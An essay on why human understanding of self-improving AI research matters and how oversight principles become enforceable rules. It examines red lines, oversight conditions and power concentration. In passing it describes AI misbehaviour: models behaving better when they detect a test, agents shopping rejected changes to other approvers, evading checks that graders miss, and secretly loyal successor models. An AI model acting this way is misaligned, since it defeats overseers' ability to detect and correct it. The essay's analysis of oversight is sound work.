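Compensation is easier to arrange than fair blame. A law can make a company pay for any harm its models cause, whether or not anybody understood them. People harmed when a model rejected their claims would get their money, but they would also want to know why it rejected them and whether it will happen again. Only someone who understands the model can tell them.

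### Giving reasons to the people affected

Even if the model decided every claim correctly, claimants could still object that nobody had given them a reason to accept its authority:

1. Anyone who exercises power over people must be able to give them reasons that let them judge whether that power is legitimate.
2. Nobody can give reliable reasons for decisions that nobody understands.
3. Governments and companies increasingly exercise power through AI systems that nobody understands.
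4. So a growing share of their power is illegitimate.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies a similar argument to laws, court judgments and official decisions that rely heavily on algorithms. He adapts it from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that knowing more than other people does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. If that is true of experts, it is presumably also true of a model that decides claims more accurately than officials do. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, but thinks neither is likely to succeed without risking much else that people value. He thinks societies may be creating ways of making decisions that leave little room for human participation.

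In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for computer systems that help determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they get. Both companies and states use these systems. Lazar argues that power to govern is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that it is legitimate. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions, and at least some of these explanations are a democratic duty.

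A company might reply that it only sells a product, and that training a successor doesn't govern anyone. That is reasonable for a private experiment, but not for the benefits model, because claimants can't go to another government. A model used by hundreds of millions of people falls between these cases, because people choose to use it but its maker decides which questions it will answer and how. A company that trains a dangerous model also puts people who aren't its customers at risk. The argument is strongest where people cannot refuse, and weakens as they gain real alternatives.

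A claimant needs to know which rule the model applied to her, what facts it relied on, who had the authority to put it in charge and how she can appeal. She would gain nothing from seeing the model's parameters, and very little from the grader's code. But somebody has to understand the model well enough to make sure that the explanation she gets is true. If the model's own account of its reasons is a rationalisation, an official who passes it on in clear language still misleads her.

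Some philosophers reject the first step, arguing that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people have no way to know that it is, just as an election can be fair even if the evidence is too complicated for most voters to follow. If they are right, secrecy does not by itself make power illegitimate. But it still makes illegitimate power much harder to detect, so people would have good reason to demand explanations.

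### Depending on the goodwill of others

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination. People are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can stop being kind at any time. This idea supports a third argument:

1. People are free only if they can contest and correct the power that others have over them.
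2. A society that doesn't understand how its most powerful AI systems develop can't tell when something needs correcting, or how to correct it.
3. So it depends on the goodwill of whoever, or whatever, does understand.
4. So its people are less free, even if everything goes well for them.

In the benefits case, claimants would be unfree in this sense if the company could quietly change how the model decides, even if the model approved every valid claim. Pettit has in mind domination by people and institutions. Whether an AI system could dominate anyone is debatable, but its owners certainly could. If the owners don't understand the system either, they can't correct it any better than the claimants can.

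People could lose influence over their institutions without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

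"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a state that might look better than today's, with less crime, less corruption and more efficient services. Citizens would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the law is. People might need more AI to review the system's decisions. Competition would make this hard to resist, because companies and countries that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. Solving one problem could also make another worse. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, those people would depend on the state when it no longer needed them.

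Much of this argument is about bargaining power, which people can have without much understanding. Railway workers can stop the trains without knowing how the signalling software works. People can also understand a system and be unable to change it, so step 2 describes only one way a society can lose control. At AI companies, researchers often have both bargaining power and understanding. As long as a company needs them, they can refuse to work on a project they think is dangerous, and they are likely to understand why it is dangerous. If agents can do the work, the company can easily manage without the researchers, but when they leave, it loses the people who could have explained the danger.

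Being able to correct mistakes is valuable even if mistakes are unlikely. Suppose a new way of running the benefits system has a 10% chance of turning out badly. If people can recognise the failure and undo it within two years, the expected duration of bad government is 0.2 years. If they can't undo it for 50 years, the expected duration is five years, or 25 times as long.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on history and economic reasoning, and nobody has tested their prediction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, institutions will still need people. Laws could also protect people's influence after their labour has lost its value, as they already protect the votes of people who don't work. The argument does show that good results are poor evidence that people are still in control, because a system that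 nobody can correct could also produce them, but this does not make disempowerment likely.

### Understanding for its own sake

The last argument applies even if people keep all their freedom and nothing ever goes wrong:

1. Understanding the world is valuable in itself.
2. If AI systems do the research and people stop following it, people will understand less than they could have.
3. So people lose something valuable, even if every result is true and useful.

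Mathematicians faced this problem early, because AI began to solve their hardest problems. It solved one of the biggest in September 2026, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. A week later, on 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will disrupt this process, and that other scientific and creative professions face the same threat.

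Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of this but orders the priorities differently. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so, while others solve problems in order to understand. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, is closer to the first group. But he accepts that people learn from working on problems they never solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

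Two more replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the original piece that understanding matters more than results, but notes that for decades universities have rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they publish.

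Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests changing those rewards so that universities give people who find a new and compelling explanation the kind of credit they have given for proving an open conjecture. On this view, AI could increase human understanding, because it would leave mathematicians more results to explain and more time to explain them.

This remedy would probably work less well in AI research. A theorem remains true, so people can study its proof a century later, but a training recipe may be obsolete within months, before anyone can explain why it worked. A recipe is also less obviously worth understanding for its own sake. Few people would mind not knowing why one mixture of data beat another. Many would want to know how a machine can reason at all, but they could study that later on an old model. The argument is therefore a good reason to fund research into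 how AI works, but a weak reason to delay a successor.

### Trusting experts and trusting tests

All four arguments face the objection that people already depend on knowledge they can't check. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done the whole experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular figure. Hardwig concluded that it is often more rational to trust experts than to think for oneself. Pilots similarly rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this unavoidable, and say that when one of those people fails, that person may be responsible instead of the pilot.

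Hardwig is right that no individual needs to understand everything. But for each figure in the physics paper, somebody could explain it and would have suffered professionally for inventing it. When agents do the research, some parts of the work may have no such person, and the number of these parts will grow if researchers lose understanding as they delegate. It is reasonable to trust an expert's word about something the expert understands, but much less so if the expert is only passing on what an agent reported.

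The medical ethicist Alex John London offers a different defence in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that a system's accuracy in careful tests is often more important than whether anybody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

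This is a strong argument for the benefits model. Most claimants would probably prefer a model that is right 99% of the time to an official who is right 90% of the time and can explain every mistake. A government can also give test results to the public as reasons, and more people can follow an error rate than a training method. But test results don't settle who is responsible for the errors. Matthias observed that this question remains open even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly.

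Tests are also much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. As with a sample of comprehension audits, a run of passes only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 / *n*, so after 3,000 tests it could still be one in 1,000. If the government decides two million claims a year, that rate would mean 2,000 mistakes, which a good appeals process could handle. But if a single failure could cause an irreversible disaster, one in 1,000 is far too high. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure.

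The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Aspirin is the same drug in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an AI model may detect a test and behave better during it. Each successor is also a new model with its own failure rate. Tested reliability is therefore a good basis for trusting AI with frequent decisions that people can correct, but it gives much weaker support for letting AI build successors when a hidden flaw could spread from one to the next. Human understanding is more valuable in that case because testing is less reliable.

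Human understanding also takes time to acquire, and patients may die in the meantime. Suppose a company spends an extra three months studying its successor model before releasing it, and the model would have saved 10,000 lives a year. About 2,500 people would die because of the delay. The delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of a disaster killing ten million people, provided the reduction was more than 0.025 percentage points. Since nobody can measure such a small change, this reasoning could excuse almost any delay. To justify the delay, the company would have to show that its staff could learn something in those three months that might lead them to change or withhold the model.

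Responsibility and legitimacy don't fit so easily into this kind of calculation. Doctors need a competent patient's consent even for treatment that would save the patient's life, and many people would say that a company can't make up for a lack of legitimacy by being useful either. But hardly anyone would let 2,500 people die so that engineers could enjoy a deeper understanding of their work.

### Whose understanding, and how much

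Now suppose five engineers at the company thoroughly understood how the benefits model was trained, including the grader, and accepted responsibility for the training, but told nobody outside the company how the model worked.

| Argument | Who has to understand | What they have to understand, and how deeply | Would the five engineers be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | At least one person who develops or uses the model and accepts responsibility for it | Its abilities, limits and likely effects, well enough to foresee serious harm | Probably |
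| Legitimacy | The people under its power, or others who can judge for them | Who decided, on what grounds and by what authority, well enough to challenge a decision | No |
| Freedom | People who don't depend on the company and have the power to act | How to notice that the model has gone wrong and how to correct it, without the company's help | No |
| Understanding for its own sake | A community that can teach it to others | The ideas that explain why the methods work, in depth | Barely |

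The engineers could answer for the rejected claims, because they knew about the grader or should have known, but the claimants would have no reasons they could examine or dispute. They might be less free than if nobody understood the model, because five people would now know how to make it favour some claimants over others without anyone noticing. Training 500 more engineers at the same company would make such abuse harder to hide, but claimants would still have to trust the company.

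The company could do more by explaining the model to a regulator in confidence. Claimants still couldn't examine all the evidence, but they could learn that someone independent had, what that person concluded and how to appeal. Whether this is enough for legitimacy depends on how much judgement people can reasonably leave to a representative. To make claimants less dependent on the company, the regulator would also need the power to order changes, and staff who could carry them out if the five engineers refused to help.

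## How ethical principles become institutional rules

A regulator can order a company to change its model only if someone can show that the company has broken a rule. "Humans must stay in control" is too vague to be such a rule, because two people could disagree about whether a company had complied. To make the principle enforceable, somebody has to decide which actions it covers, who must approve them, how approval is recorded, and what happens if the record is missing.

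One of the best-known principles for self-improving AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from around the world. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system able to improve or copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Those who signed it in Beijing include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Governments have since used similar wording in a ministerial statement, which listed models acting "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

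### What the Beijing sentence leaves undecided

The signatories included "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the sentence covers successor models as well as programs that rewrite themselves. But people have to approve a change before an agent makes it, and they usually learn only afterwards whether it was an improvement. A workable rule would therefore apply to kinds of action, such as altering a successor's training data, code or graders, whether or not the change turns out to help. It would also have to assess small changes together, because an agent could make a thousand changes that each have no measurable effect.

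The sentence also doesn't specify which human must approve or how much that person must understand. An engineer on a night shift could approve, as could a chief executive acting alone. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and that a company complies only if its staff understand the AI-written work they accept. No company has shown that it meets this standard, although the leading companies can say they comply if any approval counts, because people still authorise their training runs.

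Approval also means little if nobody can effectively refuse. Suppose an agent may take a rejected change to another engineer. If each engineer has a 30% chance of accepting a harmful change, and they decide independently, an agent that may ask five engineers has an 83% chance of getting the change accepted (1 − 0.7⁵).

The strictest words in the sentence are "able to". Read literally, they mean that a company violates the principle if its agents *could* start training a successor without approval, even if none ever has. This makes the principle easier to test, because testers could tell an agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems to start a training run without permission. If the agent succeeded, the company would have found the violation before any harm occurred.

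A rule based on the sentence might read as follows:

> An agent may change a successor's training data, code or graders only after two named people approve it. Neither may report to the person who requested the change. Each must write down what the change does and how it could fail. If either refuses, the change needs an outside reviewer's approval to go ahead.

An auditor could compare the record of changes with the record of approvals, and any change without two approvals would be a breach. But if agents make 8,000 such changes a week and each approval takes ten minutes, the work would occupy 67 people full-time. The company would ask for exemptions, and much of the rule's effect would depend on which ones it got.

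The signatories foresaw some of this. They asked for methods to put the red lines into practice before there was a serious risk of anyone crossing them, and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers must make their case to the authorities in their own country.

### What makes a person's approval effective

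Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

- causal power: they can change what the system does, or its effects
- epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it
- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or bored may be unable to do
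- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests

The table applies these conditions to an engineer who approves 2,000 changes in a 40-hour week and to a five-person panel with two weeks to decide whether a company may start using one successor model.

| Condition | Engineer approving 2,000 changes | Panel approving one successor |
|---|---|---|
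| Causal power | Can reject a change, but the agent may ask someone else | Can block the model, unless executives overrule the panel or staff already use it |
| Epistemic access | Has 72 seconds per change | Has two weeks, but depends on reports that agents may have written |
| Self-control | Loses concentration after hundreds of similar requests | Can concentrate, unless a launch date forces a decision |
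| Fitting intentions | Doesn't want to hold up colleagues | Members may own shares in the company |

The panel is in a better position to refuse, but much of its evidence comes from work that engineers approved in 72 seconds. If those approvals are worthless, the panel won't discover what the engineers missed by reading reports for two weeks. A company therefore can't make up for poor daily review with a single decision at the end.

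Sterz and colleagues distinguish real choices from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing a successor that cost a billion dollars to train is very unattractive, but it is a real choice if the company would comply. If a panel has never refused a model, outsiders can't tell whether its power to refuse is real. The company could test this with a drill in which the panel refuses a model and observers check whether staff lose access to it.

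An overseer needs all four conditions at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible. On this account, the engineer isn't responsible for a flaw that nobody could have found in 72 seconds, and a company can't make the engineer accountable for it just by putting the engineer's name on the approval. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with a meaningful choice. Feelings don't determine responsibility, but overseers who feel they make no difference probably have less reason to look carefully.

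The details of a rule can discourage overseers from refusing approval. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. A company should therefore require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals. They leave open how much knowledge or power an overseer needs because this depends on the situation. Their conditions are useful for identifying what an overseer lacks, but a regulator would still have to set specific minimums, such as the time spent on each review.

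### Five principles and what would break them

The moral arguments about responsibility, legitimacy and freedom support several principles for AI research. Accountability requires someone to answer for the results, and non-domination requires that nobody hold unchecked power over others. Publicity means that people with power must be able to defend their decisions openly. Precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a grave risk, and proportionality matches the strictness of a rule to the size of the risk. The rules in the table are only examples, and their deadlines would have to be tested and negotiated.

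| Principle | Open question | Possible rule | Sign of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who answers for a successor? | An executive with the power to refuse signs for each one and passes an examination on its main risks | The model is in use without a signature, or the signer can't explain the risks |
| Non-domination | Who can overrule the people in charge of the research? | Nobody can both request and approve a training run, and an outside body can halt it | One person's access keys are enough to start a run, or a run continues an hour after an order to halt |
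| Publicity | What may outsiders learn, and when? | The company publishes its reasons within 30 days and gives the regulator anything it withholds | The deadline passes, or the regulator finds that a redaction hid evidence against the company's conclusion |
| Precaution | How much evidence must come first? | A successor does no AI research until outside testers accept the company's safety case | Logs show the successor at work before the testers accepted |
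| Proportionality | Which changes deserve the strictest review? | Review becomes stricter as a change uses more computing power or becomes harder to undo | A hard-to-undo change received only a routine check |

An auditor could look for most of these signs in logs without settling any philosophical dispute. The rest need judgement. Two examiners might disagree about whether an executive has explained a risk well enough, and a regulator has to judge what withheld evidence means.

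The principles also conflict with one another. Publicity conflicts with security, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. That could include the agents, since later models learn from public text. As with METR's redacted report, the company could publish results and share methods in confidence, but someone else should decide what it may withhold.

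Accountability can conflict with non-domination. Requiring several signatures prevents one person from deciding alone, but each signer may rely on the others to catch problems. Suppose one careful reviewer finds a serious flaw 70% of the time. Three such reviewers, working independently, would find it 97% of the time. But if each became less careful and found it only 30% of the time, the three together would find it 66% of the time, less often than one careful reviewer would alone. Giving each signer a separate question to answer would reduce this problem.

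Precaution and proportionality are also hard to combine. If companies had to prove every change safe, research would stop, so they need to sort changes by risk. But they can't sort changes well without knowing the risks, and precaution matters most when the risks are unknown.

### How reactors, aircraft and banks do it

Other industries turned similar principles into rules long ago. The table gives examples from American practice.

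| Field | Rule | Where a breach would show | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operation | If a required safety system fails, operators must take a permitted remedy or shut the reactor down | Plant logs | Engineers know which systems matter |
| Airlines | Pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | Flight records | Practising the old skill prepares a pilot to take over |
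| Banks | Someone independent must challenge each important statistical model | Review files | A reviewer can identify the model's assumptions |

The nuclear rule applies precaution without a debate about the meaning of "safe", because the plant's licence specifies the required systems and the deadlines. The airline rule addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Manheim and Homewood note that aviation authorities also restrict automatic flight guidance systems to specified altitudes, speeds and weather.

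The 2011 American guidance for banks calls for "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. These roughly match fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power, three of the four conditions for oversight. The current guidance does not cover generative AI.

Such rules rest on the three assumptions that Ginns and colleagues identified, about understanding, pace and accountability. The first is the hardest to satisfy in AI research, because nobody can yet fully explain why models behave as they do. Rost (2026) argues more broadly, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. Governments already rely on officials who know far more than voters, but that gap is limited, and a much more capable AI successor could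 create a far larger one.

People in well-regulated industries also sometimes fail to understand the systems they operate. Boeing left a flight-control feature of its 737 MAX out of the pilots' manual, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But investigators could work out what the feature had done, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. If an AI company can't find out why its model misbehaves, it can't be sure that a repair has removed the cause.

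The assumption about pace has a parallel in nuclear physics. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) argues that self-improving AI stays governable for the same reason a reactor does, because certain delays slow it enough for institutions to act. In a typical reactor, most neutrons appear at once and cause further fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second, but a small fraction, less than 1%, appear seconds later. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the one before, power takes about a minute to triple, which leaves time to respond. Without the delayed neutrons, it would grow about 22,000-fold in one second.

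Pesce thinks the corresponding delays in AI, which presumably include training runs, experiments and human review, are eroding. The parallel is imperfect because an AI company can change its own schedule, while physics fixes the behaviour of neutrons. However, a government could impose a delay by law, such as the nine-month lag the AI Futures Project proposes.

Accountability is the easiest assumption to restore, because a legislature can decide who is responsible for a successor and what the penalty will be. A legislature can't create understanding by passing a law, so it can only forbid a company from going ahead until people understand the model.

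### When human oversight gives cover

Requiring a human overseer can also make things worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone rubber-stamp each decision.

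Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do this job. In London, for example, police officers checking a facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from a computer's advice, but typically in harmful ways. Explaining how an algorithm works didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

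His second criticism is that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and a judge's discretion doesn't make the score accurate when it does change one.

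The overseer may also take the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes giving the duty of oversight to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Applied to an AI company, this would mean that before letting agents write graders, the company must show that its reviewers catch most planted errors.

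Much of Green's evidence concerns people who make quick judgements about a single prediction. It applies very well to the engineer with 72 seconds, but it probably understates how well careful technical review works, because an engineer with a week to study a grader can run it, break it and ask colleagues. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight can work in some settings.

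An institution can assign a duty to a specialist group and still fail if the group lacks the time or independence to refuse approval. In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new method of measuring risk that contained spreadsheet errors. The bank's own investigation found that the reviewers may have rushed under pressure from the trading unit. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the trades the new method covered.

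### Researchers' doubts about concrete red lines

Many people who work on AI doubt that a precise rule can capture the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Most considered automated AI research a serious risk, but they were split on red lines, and even those who supported red lines saw three problems with them.

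The first problem is how to specify a rule. One participant explained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk people worry about. A limit on a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could score above it and be harmless, or below it and be dangerous. "Self-improvement" is closer to the real concern, but another participant pointed out that the term could cover even ordinary software optimisation.

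Participants also worried about enforcing red lines. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. The remaining problem was timing, because a red line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is useless. A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

That description is also a fair defence of red lines. A speed limit doesn't measure danger either, since some drivers are dangerous below it and others would be safe above it. It works because drivers know it in advance and police can measure speed. But governments set speed limits using a great deal of accident data, and nobody has comparable data on self-improving AI.

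Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Reports would help governments respond to surprises, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to stop. A government could combine the two by requiring reports now and setting a provisional threshold that expires unless experts renew it. A badly chosen threshold would then be easier to correct, though companies would lobby at every renewal.

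The study explains the researchers' reasons well but can't show how common those reasons are. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. One person developed the categories, and Claude helped sort the answers into them. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Microsoft's rules for its own models

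A company can also write rules for its models instead of its people. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. They must also treat any violation of the code as a failure, so a model that completed a task by evading a check would have failed the task.

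*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models may not expand the goals people give them, and that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override the red lines. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown orders. Microsoft plans to revise the code after a six-week public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

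Some of these rules are easy to test. Microsoft could order models to stop at random moments and count how many continue. It is much harder to check that a model never deceives anyone, because successful deception leaves no obvious sign. The rule about violations also depends on training. If a grader doesn't detect that a model evaded a check, it will reward the model for completing the task, regardless of the code's rules.

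A model that accepts shutdown gives people the power to stop it, but they still have to know when to do so, have time to act and be willing to. The code would also need to cover successors explicitly, because a successor may remain in use long after the company has retired the model that helped train it, unlike a subordinate system that only carries out part of a task.

### Who controls the people who approve

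A perfectly obedient model is also dangerous, because it will obey people who want to misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of the many people who can refuse to take part today. Automated research makes such a plot easier to hide. A company's leader could have AI systems build a successor model that is secretly loyal to that leader, and the successor could pass the loyalty on to the next model.

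No such case is known, and Davidson and colleagues describe a possible future rather than a measured trend. Six of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study also raised concentration of power as a concern, and one feared that the first organisation to automate AI research could gain permanent control over the future of AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, which would leave fewer outsiders able to notice a hidden loyalty.

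The Beijing sentence would not prevent a chief executive from ordering a secretly loyal successor, because the order itself is "explicit human approval" and the executive has probably given assistance too. A shutdown rule wouldn't prevent it either if the same executive decides who counts as an authorised person.

Dividing the authority to approve a training run would make a plot less likely to succeed. Suppose that a run needs the agreement of three out of five people, and that each has a 5% chance of being willing to join a plot. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least three would agree is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if one person could decide alone. But if the chief executive appoints all five, their choices won't be independent, and the protection could be much weaker. Some of the five should therefore owe their positions to someone else, such as a regulator or an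 elected staff body. They would also need their own technical experts, because all five could otherwise miss a hidden loyalty in the model.

Governments could abuse the same power. An official who can order a company to stop a project could threaten to do so unless the company builds something for the government's private use. A safer arrangement lets several bodies halt the work, lets no single body direct it, and requires a public record each time a government uses its authority over a company. Security may require a short delay in publishing that record, but a permanent exemption would protect the secret arrangements that the rule is meant to prevent.
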